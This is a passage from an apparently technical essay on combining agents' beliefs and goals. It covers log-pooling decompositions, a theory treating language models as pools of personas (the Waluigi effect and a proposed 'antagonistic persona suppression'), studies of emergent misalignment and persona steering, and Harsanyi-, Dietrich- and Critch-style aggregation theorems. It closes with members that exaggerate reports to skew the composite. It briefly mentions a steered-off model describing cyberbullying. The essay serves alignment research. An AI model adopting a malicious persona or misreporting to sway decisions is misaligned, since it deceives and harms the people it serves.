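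Both members can also gain when the pool isn't perfectly symmetric. If the pool is (0.978, 0.0115, 0.0105), the covariances are no longer zero, and a perturbation of 0.1 makes one member lose 0.00008, consistent with the theorem. But with a perturbation of 0.2, the members gain 0.0017 and 0.0004, even though their policies still differ by less than one percentage point on every outcome. The theorem guarantees a loser only for "sufficiently small" perturbations, and the threshold can be very low.

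### Which subagents are real

These results take the members as given. This is reasonable for separate AI systems, because we can query each one. But with subagents inside a single model, we observe only the composite, and different sets of members can produce the same composite probabilities.

Suppose a model answers a question helpfully with probability 0.5, evasively with probability 0.3 and rudely with probability 0.2, and call this distribution $P$. We can give half the weight to any subagent $Q$ that assigns every outcome a positive probability, then solve for the partner that makes the pool equal $P$. The partner's probability for each outcome $o$ is proportional to $P(o)^2/Q(o)$.

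| | Helpful | Evasive | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Posited rude subagent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Its partner | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Posited helpful subagent | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Its partner | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The model can be described equally well as a very rude subagent restrained by a polite one or as a very helpful subagent held back by one that is often rude, because both pairs produce identical behaviour.

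Lee and colleagues prove this in general. Any strictly positive distribution factors into any number of members, under any weights, as long as at least two weights are positive. The members can all differ from one another and from the composite. An analyst can also choose several subagents in advance, such as desires for food, rest and company, and then add one more member so that together they produce the composite. This fails only if a member assigns an outcome zero probability, which vetoes that outcome for the composite.

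Lee and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, since people seem to have an unlimited number of overlapping desires and the framework can represent them all. But the existence of a decomposition is not evidence that the model actually contains those subagents, since every model, even a harmless one, has a decomposition with a malicious member.

Requiring every member to gain rules out some ways to split a composite but can leave many others. The composite (0.978, 0.011, 0.011) is the pool of the two members in the earlier example, which gain 0.129 each. It is also the pool of (0.967, 0.029, 0.004) and (0.967, 0.004, 0.029), which gain 0.026 each, and of a continuous range of pairs between these two pairs. More generally, if every member of a split strictly gains, we can change the members slightly without changing the pool, and they will all still gain.

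Identifying real subagents therefore takes evidence from outside the pooling formula. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, an informal set of notes, reports a criterion that Ngo suggested in conversation. A part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. The notes contrast this with a view associated with the biologist Michael Levin, in which each part of a system is slightly less agentic than the whole and there is no sharp line where agency begins. Ngo's criterion would exclude most of the distributions that the factoring theorems permit. But it concerns how a part responds to different situations, whereas the theory analyses a model's distribution at a single step.

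Lee and colleagues nevertheless apply their theory to language models by treating the members of a decomposition as personas that emerged during training. The factoring theorems cannot confirm this interpretation, because they allow many other sets of members that produce the same behaviour.

### Strengthening a good persona

The application concerns the *Waluigi effect*, which Cleo Nardo described in a 2023 forum post. After developers train a language model to have a good property such as helpfulness, users may find it easier to get the opposite behaviour from it, often through role-play. The name comes from Nintendo's games, where Waluigi is Luigi's villainous counterpart. In Lee and colleagues' model, Luigi is a benevolent persona with some weight in the pool, and a Waluigi is any persona that tends to favour the outcomes Luigi disfavours.

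In this argument, training raises Luigi's weight while a constraint keeps the model's total behaviour close to what it was. The extra weight moves the composite towards Luigi's favourite outcomes. If that would change the composite more than the constraint allows, another change must offset it. A Waluigi could gain weight, or another well-behaved persona could lose weight.

To make this precise, let $c_i$ be the covariance, under the composite, between persona i's log-probabilities and Luigi's. Persona i is aligned with Luigi if $c_i$ is at least zero and anti-aligned if it is negative. Let s be the standard deviation of Luigi's log-probabilities, δ the increase in Luigi's weight and ε the largest permitted change in the composite's log-probabilities, measured as a root mean square. Leaving out a small approximation error, the theorem is

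$$\sum_{\text{anti-aligned}} |c_i|\,(\text{weight gained}) \;\ge\; \delta s^2 - \varepsilon s - \sum_{\text{aligned}} c_j\,(\text{weight lost}).$$

The left-hand side is the push from personas opposed to Luigi. It has to be positive only if Luigi's push, $\delta s^2$, exceeds the permitted change plus the push from aligned personas that lose weight.

The result assumes that the model is a logarithmic pool of fixed personas, so training changes only their weights. The weights must still sum to one, and their changes must be small enough for a first-order approximation. The composite must also stay close to its original behaviour, even though training has strengthened Luigi by more than that limit would otherwise allow.

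Lee and colleagues justify the limit in two ways. First, developers often penalise a fine-tuned model for diverging from the original, and a small Kullback–Leibler budget of B nats corresponds to an ε of about √(2B), so a budget of 0.02 nats gives an ε of about 0.2. This constraint is realistic, although such a penalty may also limit how much training strengthens Luigi in the first place. Second, they argue that staying close to the original preserves a composite that benefits all its members. But the openness theorem shows only that staying close is sufficient, and a model might move much further and still benefit every member. Ordinary training also does not reward a model for keeping its subagents better off.

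To conclude that a particular Waluigi must grow stronger, Lee and colleagues also assume that the model has only one anti-aligned persona and that no aligned persona loses weight. These assumptions contradict the others. Weight changes sum to zero, so if Luigi gains δ and no other aligned persona loses weight, the lone Waluigi must lose at least δ. The composite then moves towards Luigi by more than the limit allows. No model therefore fits this special case, although the general inequality remains valid.

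If aligned personas can lose weight, Waluigi's weight can rise or fall. Suppose three personas differ only along one line from harmful to helpful, with Luigi at 1 and Waluigi at −1. If Luigi gains 0.1 in weight and the composite must stay exactly where it was, the change in Waluigi's weight depends on the third persona's position.

| Position of the third persona | Change in Luigi's weight | Change in the third persona's weight | Change in Waluigi's weight |
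|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (mildly helpful) | +0.100 | −0.133 | +0.033 |
| 1 (as helpful as Luigi) | +0.100 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 3 (more helpful than Luigi) | +0.100 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

Waluigi grows stronger only if Luigi displaces a persona less helpful than Luigi. That may well be common, since developers presumably promote an unusually helpful persona, but it is an additional assumption about the model.

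Even when Waluigi's weight rises, the model does not behave worse overall, because the theorem holds its total behaviour nearly fixed. The danger would have to come from prompts that bring out Waluigi more easily once it has more weight. The Waluigi effect is supposed to work this way, but the theorem does not describe how prompts change the weights.

### Eliciting a bad persona in order to suppress it

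Based on the framework, Lee and colleagues recommend what they call antagonistic persona suppression, in which developers deliberately elicit the Waluigi and then suppress it. They claim that this reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone, for the same permitted change in behaviour.

Let A be the set of bad outcomes, and let $\mathbf{1}_A$ be 1 for bad outcomes and 0 for others. A small change ΔL in the composite's log-probabilities changes the probability of A by approximately $\mathrm{Cov}_P(\Delta L, \mathbf{1}_A)$. The personas' log-probabilities determine the directions in which training can move the composite. If ΔL has length at most ε, the largest possible reduction in the probability of A is approximately ε times the length of the projection of $\mathbf{1}_A - P(A)$ onto the span of those directions. If eliciting a Waluigi adds a new direction that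 correlates with A, the possible reduction increases.

For example, suppose bad outcomes have a probability of 0.1 and ε is 0.1. Perfect control would reduce their probability by 0.03. If the available directions capture 60 per cent of the required length, the best reduction is 0.018. If a new direction raises this share to 80 per cent, the best reduction is 0.024.

The theorem in the main text omits two conditions that appear in the appendix. The Waluigi must add something outside the directions the existing personas span, and that addition must correlate with the bad outcomes. If the existing personas already span every possible direction, eliciting another one achieves nothing. With three outcomes, two sufficiently different personas are enough to span every direction. A language model with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens has much more room for new directions.

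The mathematics is sound under these conditions, but it doesn't depend on the new persona being *bad*. The optimisation can push either way along a direction, so adding a persona that strongly avoids A increases control exactly as much as adding its opposite. The result compares having an extra direction with not having one, so it doesn't establish that evil personas are better training tools than good ones.

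The suppression step also has a problem, because giving weight to a persona that had none in the pool and then removing it only returns the composite to where it began. Reducing bad outcomes further would require a negative weight, which the definition of a pool forbids but the theorem's optimisation allows. The theorem also doesn't count the elicitation step towards the budget, although training a model to misbehave changes its behaviour too. The recommendation could still work if eliciting the persona teaches the network a representation that later training can suppress, but the theorem doesn't address this hypothesis about learning.

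### Evidence from trained models

Lee and colleagues report no experiments on either claim, and there appears to be no direct test by other researchers. Two studies of personas in language models bear on the assumptions.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on the narrow task of writing insecure code. This may happen because fine-tuning shifts weight towards a toxic persona the model already had. To test this, the researchers asked the base versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 to play eight toxic personas while answering a standard questionnaire about moral values. The toxic personas scored low on care and fairness, even when their scores for loyalty, authority or purity reached the maximum. The models fine-tuned on insecure code kept high scores for care and fairness while their other scores rose, a profile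 that none of the eight personas matched.

The mismatch is evidence that the change wasn't purely a shift towards these toxic personas, and so evidence against the assumption that fine-tuning changes only the weights of fixed personas. It isn't decisive, because the researchers tried only eight personas, and a shift in weights would produce a blend of the toxic persona and the original model, not the toxic persona alone. The experiment also doesn't test the Waluigi theorem, because the researchers trained models on bad code instead of strengthening a good persona.

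*The Assistant Axis* (2026) comes closer to strengthening a good persona. It compares how Llama 3.3 70B answers harmful questions with and without steering towards its default Assistant persona. In one example, the prompt tells the model to play a resentful cyberbully, and the unsteered model describes setting up fake accounts to torment people. Such comparisons can show whether steering reduces a harmful role's influence on the answer, but they don't hold the model's overall behaviour fixed or measure whether an opposing persona has gained weight.

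Researchers could test the balancing argument directly by strengthening a good persona by the same amount under increasingly tight limits on total change, and measuring how easily prompts elicit its opposite. Under the theorem, the offset must grow as the limit tightens, so they would also have to check whether it came from a stronger bad persona or a weaker good one. A fair test of the suppression claim would count the behavioural change from eliciting the bad persona toward the limit, and would include a control in which developers add a new good persona instead.

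## Joint decisions by members who differ in beliefs and goals

Agent B at the reservoir expects floods but wants to prevent them, so a composite that includes B needs a probability distribution and a separate utility function. The composite can then choose the action with the highest expected utility, as any single decision-maker would.

We might at least require such a composite to satisfy the Pareto condition, meaning that it prefers one option to another whenever every member does. This is easy when the members share their beliefs, but nearly impossible when they don't, unless we give up something else.

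### Harsanyi's theorem

The classic result comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered choices between lotteries, which give each outcome a stated probability. His theorem has three explicit premises:

1. Every member ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
2. The composite also ranks them by expected utility, using some utility function U of its own.
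3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the composite is too.

It follows that U is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

$$U = \sum_i w_i U_i + c.$$

The proof starts from the list of expected utilities that a lottery gives the members. By the third premise, two lotteries with the same list are equally good for the composite, so its expected utility depends only on the list. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities for the two, and the same is true of the composite. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

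The third premise covers only indifference, so it allows a weight to be zero or negative. Dietrich (2021) explains how to fix this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. If the composite must weakly prefer any option that all members weakly prefer, no weight is negative. If it must also strictly prefer such an option whenever at least one member does, every weight is positive.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. Doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone chooses a common scale. Harsanyi read his result as support for utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total well-being. Dietrich calls this reading controversial, since the utilities that describe someone's choices among lotteries may not measure their well-being.

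The word "lottery" implies a fourth premise, that all members accept the same probabilities. Suppose the reservoir agents agree that each kind of week has a probability of one third. Holding the water then has an expected value of −20 for Agent A. If holding it is worth 60 to Agent C and releasing it is worth 0 to both, a composite of the two holds the water whenever C's weight is above one quarter. With the probabilities agreed, the two might still argue about the weight.

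### A gamble that both members want

Now the agents' beliefs differ. Agent A thinks state s has a probability of 0.9, and Agent B thinks it has a probability of 0.1. A gamble pays A +1 in state s and −2 in state t, and it pays B the reverse. Refusing the gamble is worth 0 to both.

| | Payoff in s | Payoff in t | Probability of s | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | +1 | −2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
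| Agent B | −2 | +1 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Composite with equal weights | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both agents want the gamble, yet the composite refuses it. Pooling their beliefs differently wouldn't change this. The gamble's averaged utility is −0.5 in both states, so its expected value is the same whatever the composite believes.

Unequal weights can make the composite accept this gamble if they favour the same agent's beliefs and utility. A composite that adopts A's beliefs and gives A's utility a weight of 0.75 expects +0.1 and accepts. But it then rejects other gambles that both members favour. Suppose another gamble pays A 0.1 in either state and pays B −2 in s and +1 in t. A expects 0.1 and B expects 0.7, but the composite expects −0.35 because it evaluates B's payoffs with A's beliefs.

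The trouble is general, and the proof is short. Suppose the composite has a distribution P and a utility function U, and it satisfies Harsanyi's third premise for all gambles on the disputed states as well as for lotteries. Harsanyi's argument for lotteries shows that U is a sum of the $U_i$ with weights $w_i$. The same argument for gambles shows that the composite's expected utility is a sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own beliefs, with some weights $c_i$. If the members' utilities can vary independently of one another, both descriptions must give the same importance to member i's utility in state s:

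$$P(s)\,w_i = P_i(s)\,c_i \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Adding this up over all states gives $w_i = c_i$. So any member with weight in the composite's goals must already hold the composite's beliefs, $P = P_i$. If no two members have the same beliefs, only one of them can have any weight.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility theorem of this kind in 1979 for groups that merge beliefs and utilities separately, and Philippe Mongin extended the analysis in 1995. As Dietrich summarises that work, once beliefs differ, no group preference based on expected utility can satisfy the Pareto condition. Requiring less rationality of the group doesn't obviously help. Dietrich cites a result by Chambers and Hayashi that the full Pareto condition conflicts even with much weaker requirements, namely that the group's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy one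 of two further axioms.

The simplest solution is to remove the disagreement. If A and B differ because each has seen something the other hasn't, they can exchange evidence, and Harsanyi's theorem applies once they agree. *Attitude Aggregation for Democratically Structured Groups* (Hart, 2017) goes further and defines the group's attitudes as those of an imaginary steward, a rational agent whose only evidence is the members' honest testimony. A steward who considered A and B equally reliable would presumably put s near 0.5 and refuse the gamble. But A and B may still disagree after hearing everything, in which case both would still want the gamble.

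### Shifting weight towards the better forecaster

Another way out is to keep the full Pareto condition and drop the assumption that the composite has one fixed set of goals. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two nations that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. They will share it only if the arrangement appeals to each nation, judged by its own beliefs, so Critch asks what any Pareto-optimal policy for the shared system must look like. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one member more expected utility without giving another less.

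The derivation starts from the fact that the system can choose between policies at random. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the two members' expected utilities. Random choice fills in the straight lines between points, so the points form a convex region. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on its outer edge, and through any point on that edge we can draw a line that touches the region without cutting it. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, and the policy π maximises

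$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[U_i;\pi],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is an expected value under member i's own beliefs. Now suppose the system makes an observation o before it acts. We can split the sum by observation:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[U_i;\pi] = \sum_o \Big(\sum_i w_i P_i(o)\,\mathbb{E}_i[U_i \mid o;\pi]\Big).$$

The system knows o when it acts, so it can maximise the bracket for each observation separately. Inside the bracket, member i's utility is weighted by $w_i P_i(o)$ instead of $w_i$. After a series of observations, the weight is $w_i$ times the probability that member i gave to the whole series, taking the system's own actions as given. A member that predicted the observations well therefore gains influence over the system's goals as well as its forecast. If the members share all their beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the extra factor cancels, leaving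 Harsanyi's fixed weights.

Suppose two agents want the same prize, which the composite can divide, and each agent's utility is the share it receives. Agent A is 90% sure of state s, and Agent B is 90% sure of state t. They start with equal weights. If the composite observes s, the weights become 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so it gives A the whole prize. If it observes t, it gives B the whole prize. Each agent therefore expects 0.9 of the prize, compared with half under an even split.

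With these utilities, a composite with fixed equal weights would be indifferent between all ways of dividing the prize, so it might settle the bet by chance. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses an example that rules this out. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

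If the robot that serves them gives a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob, each of them expects 27. No fixed weights give both of them that much. With a weight of r on Alice, giving her the whole cake is worth 30r, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. If r is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake and each person gets 20. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At either boundary, it can split the cake or give it all to one particular person, so the other person still gets at most 20.

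The shifting weights lead to an all-or-nothing outcome only when the members disagree strongly enough. After seeing red, the robot values giving Alice the whole cake at 30 times her new weight and splitting it at 20, so it gives her the whole cake only if her weight exceeds two thirds. If Alice and Bob had each been only 60% sure, the robot would have split the cake whichever color it saw.

The weights update by Bayes' rule, just as they do when a linear pool updates coherently. Critch explains the connection with an imaginary coin that decides, before anything else happens, both whose model of the world is correct and whose utility function is worth pursuing. A composite uncertain about the coin would learn about it from its observations and behave exactly as the theorem requires. In this sense the composite is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but it treats whose goals matter as a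 fact to discover. Critch calls the coin a fiction and grants that many people would consider this mixture of "is" and "ought" a type error.

The same rule accepts the gamble in the earlier table because it evaluates each member's payoffs using that member's beliefs, and the weighted sum is +0.7. The impossibility proof does not apply to this rule because the composite's utility function now varies by state.

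Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built an agent for two members in a small grid world based on a frozen lake. One member wanted the agent to reach Goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted Goal 2 and believed that moves fail with probability 0.2. When moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards Goal 2 but turned towards Goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first member by 1/0.8, so eight raise them about sixfold. When moves could fail, the first move failed. The member who wanted Goal 1 had given that event a probability of zero, so it immediately and permanently lost all its influence.

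Desai and colleagues also estimated, at each step, how much reward the losing member still expected. In the run with no failures, the second member's expectation stayed high until the agent turned, and then fell sharply. The main practical drawback of the arrangement is that one member will later have a reason to leave, even though both are glad to sign at the start. The researchers acknowledge that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment confirms that the algorithm settles bets as intended, but doesn't show that members would honour them.

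Critch lists other gaps. Pareto optimality is a weak standard, since a policy that serves one member and ignores the other can satisfy it. A usable agreement must also give each member at least what it could get without one. The theorem assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want his information before she bets against him, and she might give up some of her weight to get it. The theorem also assumes that the members report their beliefs and goals honestly.

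### Gains that rest on contradictory beliefs

When A and B both expect +0.7 from their gamble, at least one of them is badly wrong. If the true probability of s is p, the gamble is worth 3p − 2 to A and 1 − 3p to B. On average, A gains only if p is above two thirds, and B only if p is below one third. Between those values, both lose on average. Their payoffs add up to −1 whatever the value of p, so a composite that refuses the gamble seems to benefit its members overall.

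Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. The members agree only because they disagree about both the facts and the goals, and the two disagreements cancel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, conclude that society need not endorse such a choice. They restrict the Pareto condition to options whose results depend only on events to which all members give the same probability. This removes the impossibility. The composite's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs are a linear pool of their beliefs.

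Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different filter, which counts a unanimous preference only if a single shared belief could justify it for every member. They argue that trade resulting from different tastes is fine, because tastes can't be mistaken, but that trade resulting from incompatible beliefs suggests somebody is mistaken. The gamble fails this test because no value of p is both above two thirds and below one third. It would pass if the losses were −0.5 instead of −2, because both agents would then expect to gain at p = ½ and could accept the gamble without disagreeing about s.

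The objection to Critch's composite is strongest when the bet reduces the total that the members receive. The cake policy leaves one person with 30 and the other with nothing, whereas an even split would have given them 40 in total. In the divisible-prize example, the total is 1 with or without the bet, so the bet only moves the prize from the agent that was wrong to the agent that was right. If the composite refused such a bet, two agents who wanted it could still make it with each other, and the refusal would then achieve little.

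The composite's purpose also matters. Critch wants an agreement that both parties will sign, and each will decide whether to sign based on its own beliefs. They may never agree to create a composite that overrules them for their own good. But the gains that members expect are poor evidence for a designer who wants to know whether they will actually be better off. In the prize example, the two agents expect a total of 1.8 prizes when only one exists.

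The critics also face a more awkward problem, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal which unanimities are spurious. Dietrich points out that choices determine an agent's beliefs only if we assume that it values a given outcome the same in every state, and no choice can test that assumption. Agent A accepts the same gambles as an agent that considers s and t equally likely but weights payoffs by 1.8 in s and 0.2 in t. The gamble's expected value for this second agent is ½ × 1.8 × 1 − ½ × 0.2 × 2, which is again +0.7. If we redescribe B in the same way, the two agents have identical beliefs and their agreement isn't spurious. We can often ask people what they believe, but this ambiguity is hard to dismiss for AI agents that we know mainly through what they do.

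Dietrich describes two opposite reactions to the ambiguity. Someone who thinks beliefs are real mental states might become more wary of the Pareto condition, since any unanimity could hide conflicting beliefs. Someone who thinks there are no mental states behind the choices might return to the full Pareto condition. He attributes the second kind of view to Sprumont.

### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich sees two further weaknesses in the proposal by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. One is that members can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. In his example, everyone strongly believes that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy, some because they think the government's advisers said so and told the truth, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. The restricted Pareto condition still treats this as genuine agreement.

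The other weakness is that the composite changes its mind in ways it would not have endorsed beforehand. Dietrich shows this with a story adapted from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, in which two gentlemen consider a duel. In the first of three possible states, the first gentleman is stronger and would win. In the second state, the second gentleman is stronger, and in the third, he has a better weapon. The first gentleman assigns these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second assigns 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. They then learn that neither has a better weapon. Not fighting is worth 0 in every state.

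| | Utility if the first wins | Utility if the second wins | Expected utility of the duel before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 1 | −5 | +0.10 | +0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0 | 1 | +0.85 | +0.50 |
| Group with linear beliefs | 0.5 | −2 | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group with geometric beliefs | 0.5 | −2 | −0.74 | +0.01 |

The linear pool depends on whether pooling or updating comes first, as with the storm warning at the reservoir, and here the order reverses a decision. If the group pools the gentlemen's beliefs first and then updates on the news, the duel has an expected utility of +0.08, so the group would plan to fight. When the news comes, the group instead averages the gentlemen's updated beliefs, gets −0.19 and backs out. Anyone who can predict such reversals can exploit them. Dietrich notes that letting the weights depend on the members' current opinions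 doesn't prevent the reversals unless one member dictates the beliefs. Critch's composite avoids them by using a record of how well each member predicted in the past.

Dietrich instead asks which rules make the group fully rational with no such memory. He requires four things of the composite:

- It maximises expected utility.
- When all members learn something, its new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
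- Its preferences change continuously with those of its members.
- If all members have the same beliefs about everything and are all indifferent between two options, it is indifferent too.

The last of these requirements is a much weaker Pareto condition, which spurious agreement cannot trigger. Dietrich proves that, for members with fixed utility functions, the only rules that meet all four requirements give the composite a weighted linear average of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and a geometric average of their beliefs, known as a logarithmic pool.

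The linear part comes from Harsanyi's theorem, which shows that U is a weighted sum of the members' utilities when their beliefs agree. Learning changes beliefs but not utilities, so U must be the same weighted sum when beliefs differ.

For the geometric part, suppose everyone learns that the true state is either s or t. Each member's beliefs then reduce to the ratio $P_i(s)/P_i(t)$. Bayes' rule keeps the composite's ratio unchanged, so that ratio can depend only on the members' ratios. If there is a third state r, the ratio of s to r is the ratio of s to t times the ratio of t to r, for each member and for the composite. The rule that combines the members' ratios must therefore turn products into products. The only continuous functions that do this raise each member's ratio to a fixed power and multiply the results. The theorem fails when there are exactly two states, because there is no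 third state to link the ratios, and linear beliefs then satisfy the requirements as well.

Because the belief weights are separate from the goal weights, a designer could give Agent C most of the weight on the forecast, since it has the best weather model, and Agent B most of the weight on the goals, since the villages have the most to lose. Dietrich shows that when members' utilities can also change, both sets of weights may depend on the utilities but still not on the beliefs.

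The composite of Lee and colleagues has the same form, with one set of weights for both beliefs and goals, but Dietrich's theorem doesn't justify their rule. The theorem assumes that evidence changes members' beliefs without changing their goals, but a member whose utility is its log-probability acquires new goals whenever it learns something.

The table shows a drawback of Dietrich's rule, which is that the group can refuse an option every member wants. Before the news, both gentlemen want the duel, but the group refuses it at −0.74. It would also refuse the gamble between A and B. The duel may not be a case of spurious agreement. If both gentlemen gave the first a 0.9 chance of winning, the first would expect +0.4 and the second, who doesn't mind losing, would expect +0.1. Since a single shared belief can justify the duel for both of them, their agreement passes the no-betting test, a plausible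 filter for spurious agreement, but the rule still overrides it.

Dietrich conjectures that his requirements cannot be reconciled with the stronger condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. A rule that satisfied both would have to use linear and geometric pooling at once, and these give the same result for all beliefs only if one member's beliefs get all the weight.

### Markets and vetoes

All these composites have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options they prefer one or are indifferent. A group could instead act only when nobody objects. It would accept the gamble between A and B, since both want it, and this rule guarantees that it satisfies the Pareto condition. When its members disagree, the group has no preference and keeps things as they are. Markets work roughly like this, because a trade goes through only if everyone taking part consents.

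AI alignment researchers disagree about whether such a group is an agent. Those who say it isn't start from arguments meant to show that any competent system maximises some utility function. The usual argument is that a system without one could be led through a series of trades that leaves it with less than it began with. This can't happen to a group whose members can each veto a trade, because every trade it accepts leaves no member worse off in that member's own judgment.

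A group whose members can each veto a trade misses some gains. Suppose someone offers a trade that takes 1 unit of some good from A and gives 3 to B, and then another that takes 1 from B and gives 3 to A. A vetoes the first and B vetoes the second, though accepting both would have left each member 2 units better off. An agent with complete preferences that valued both members' holdings would not have passed up this gain.

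A market's behaviour also depends on who owns what. Suppose Alice cares twice as much about peppers as about mushrooms, with utility 2 ln p + ln m for p peppers and m mushrooms, and Bob has the opposite tastes. Together they own 100 of each. If Alice owns nearly everything, a mushroom is worth about half a pepper, so the market will sell a mushroom for one pepper. If Bob owns nearly everything, a mushroom is worth about two peppers, so the market will not make the same trade. No utility function of the total stock of goods alone can explain both results.

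Describing the outcomes in more detail might resolve the example of Alice and Bob, but it doesn't resolve the vetoed trades. A market may have preferences over who gets what, even if it has none over the totals. But the description of the vetoed trades already includes who gains and who loses.

Defenders of group agency have a better answer to the vetoed trades, which is that members who value resources would look for a way to take both offers and share the proceeds. Even if they couldn't pay each other, they could commit in advance. Suppose A and B know that exactly one of the two trades will come, each with probability ½. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, compared with 0 under the veto rule. A composite that maximised the sum of their utilities would also accept either offer. So members tend to behave together like a single agent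 when they can make binding agreements, but not when each keeps a veto over every step.

Members who can make binding agreements still have to decide how much weight each member's utility gets. Utilities have no common scale, so the members need some further standard, such as a shared idea of a fair split, to choose among the many Pareto-optimal agreements. Many real systems also can't make binding agreements. The organs of a body compete for energy but have no way to commit to a division of it, and a tendency inside a neural network seems to be in much the same position. People who study markets and organisms as they are therefore have reason to work with incomplete preferences, even if better-coordinated groups would come to have complete ones.

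Some difficulties with beliefs remain even without completeness. Dietrich cites a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues that a group can combine incomplete preferences based on imprecise beliefs while respecting the Pareto condition. (An agent with imprecise beliefs has a set of candidate distributions instead of one.) But *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a dual version of that condition, which does not follow from the ordinary one, is incompatible with respecting the members' tastes. This holds even if all members start from the same set of candidate distributions, so conflicting beliefs can't be the cause.

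Philosophers also disagree about whether groups are agents in any deeper sense. Hart distinguishes people who regard all talk of group agents as metaphor or error from "thin" realists, who think facts about a group reduce to facts about its members, and "robust" realists, who think they don't. Hart is a robust realist, but says his project needs only the claim that modelling groups as agents is fruitful. By that standard, whether to treat a group as an agent depends on the group. A model with one utility function predicts that A and B will accept both trades, which is right if they have made a binding agreement but wrong if each can still refuse.

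## Members who misreport, and rules that keep them honest

Critch's theorem assumes that members report their beliefs and goals honestly, and so does every pooling rule. A pool combines the distributions its members report, so a member that cares about what the composite does can often get a result it prefers by misreporting its distribution.

No composite can satisfy both members when they are equally weighted and have the policies (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The first member can exaggerate by reporting (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and the second by reporting (0.01, 0.98, 0.01).

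| Reports | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.425, 0.425, 0.150 | 0.450, 0.450, 0.100 |
| First exaggerates | 0.721, 0.206, 0.073 | 0.540, 0.405, 0.055 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.476, 0.476, 0.048 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.010 |

If only the first member exaggerates, it raises the pooled probability of its favourite outcome from 0.42 to 0.72 under the logarithmic pool, but only from 0.45 to 0.54 under the linear pool. Because it has half the weight in the linear pool, even reporting certainty would raise that probability only to 0.55. The logarithmic pool has no such limit, and if the first member gave each of the other outcomes a probability of one in a million, the pool would give its favourite more than 0.99.

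When both exaggerate, their favourites are equally likely again, and the third outcome falls from 0.15 to about 0.05 in the logarithmic pool. Neither member minds, because each rates the third outcome no higher than the other's favourite. But exaggeration can also lower the probability of an outcome that both would accept as a compromise. In the second week at the reservoir, Agent A favoured a dry week, Agent B favoured a flood, and both gave a normal week 0.32. Suppose we treat those distributions as policies, and each agent can either report honestly or put 0.98 on its favourite and 0.01 on each of the others. The table gives A's expected welfare and then B's under the logarithmic pool, calculated from their true log-probabilities.

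| | B is honest | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | −1.49, −1.49 | −2.20, −1.23 |
| A exaggerates | −1.23, −2.20 | −1.80, −1.80 |

A and B each do better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. If both exaggerate, the probability of a normal week falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and each agent is 0.31 nats worse off than if both had been honest. The loss comes from understating the probability of a normal week, which is the compromise between them. If each agent instead squared its probabilities and rescaled them, the probability of a normal week would rise to 0.67.

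### Vetoes and copies

A member of a logarithmic pool can also misuse its veto. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted members give a flood a probability of 0.5, and the tenth wants the composite to ignore floods. If the tenth reports a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the pool's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01. In a linear pool, the tenth member could lower it only to 0.45.

The composite could reject any probability below 0.01, so that the tenth member could lower the pooled probability only to 0.39. But this rule would also reject honest reports, such as a zero from a member who has seen a coin land heads and rules out every sequence that begins with tails. A reported zero looks the same whether the member knows the outcome is impossible or only wants the group to believe it is.

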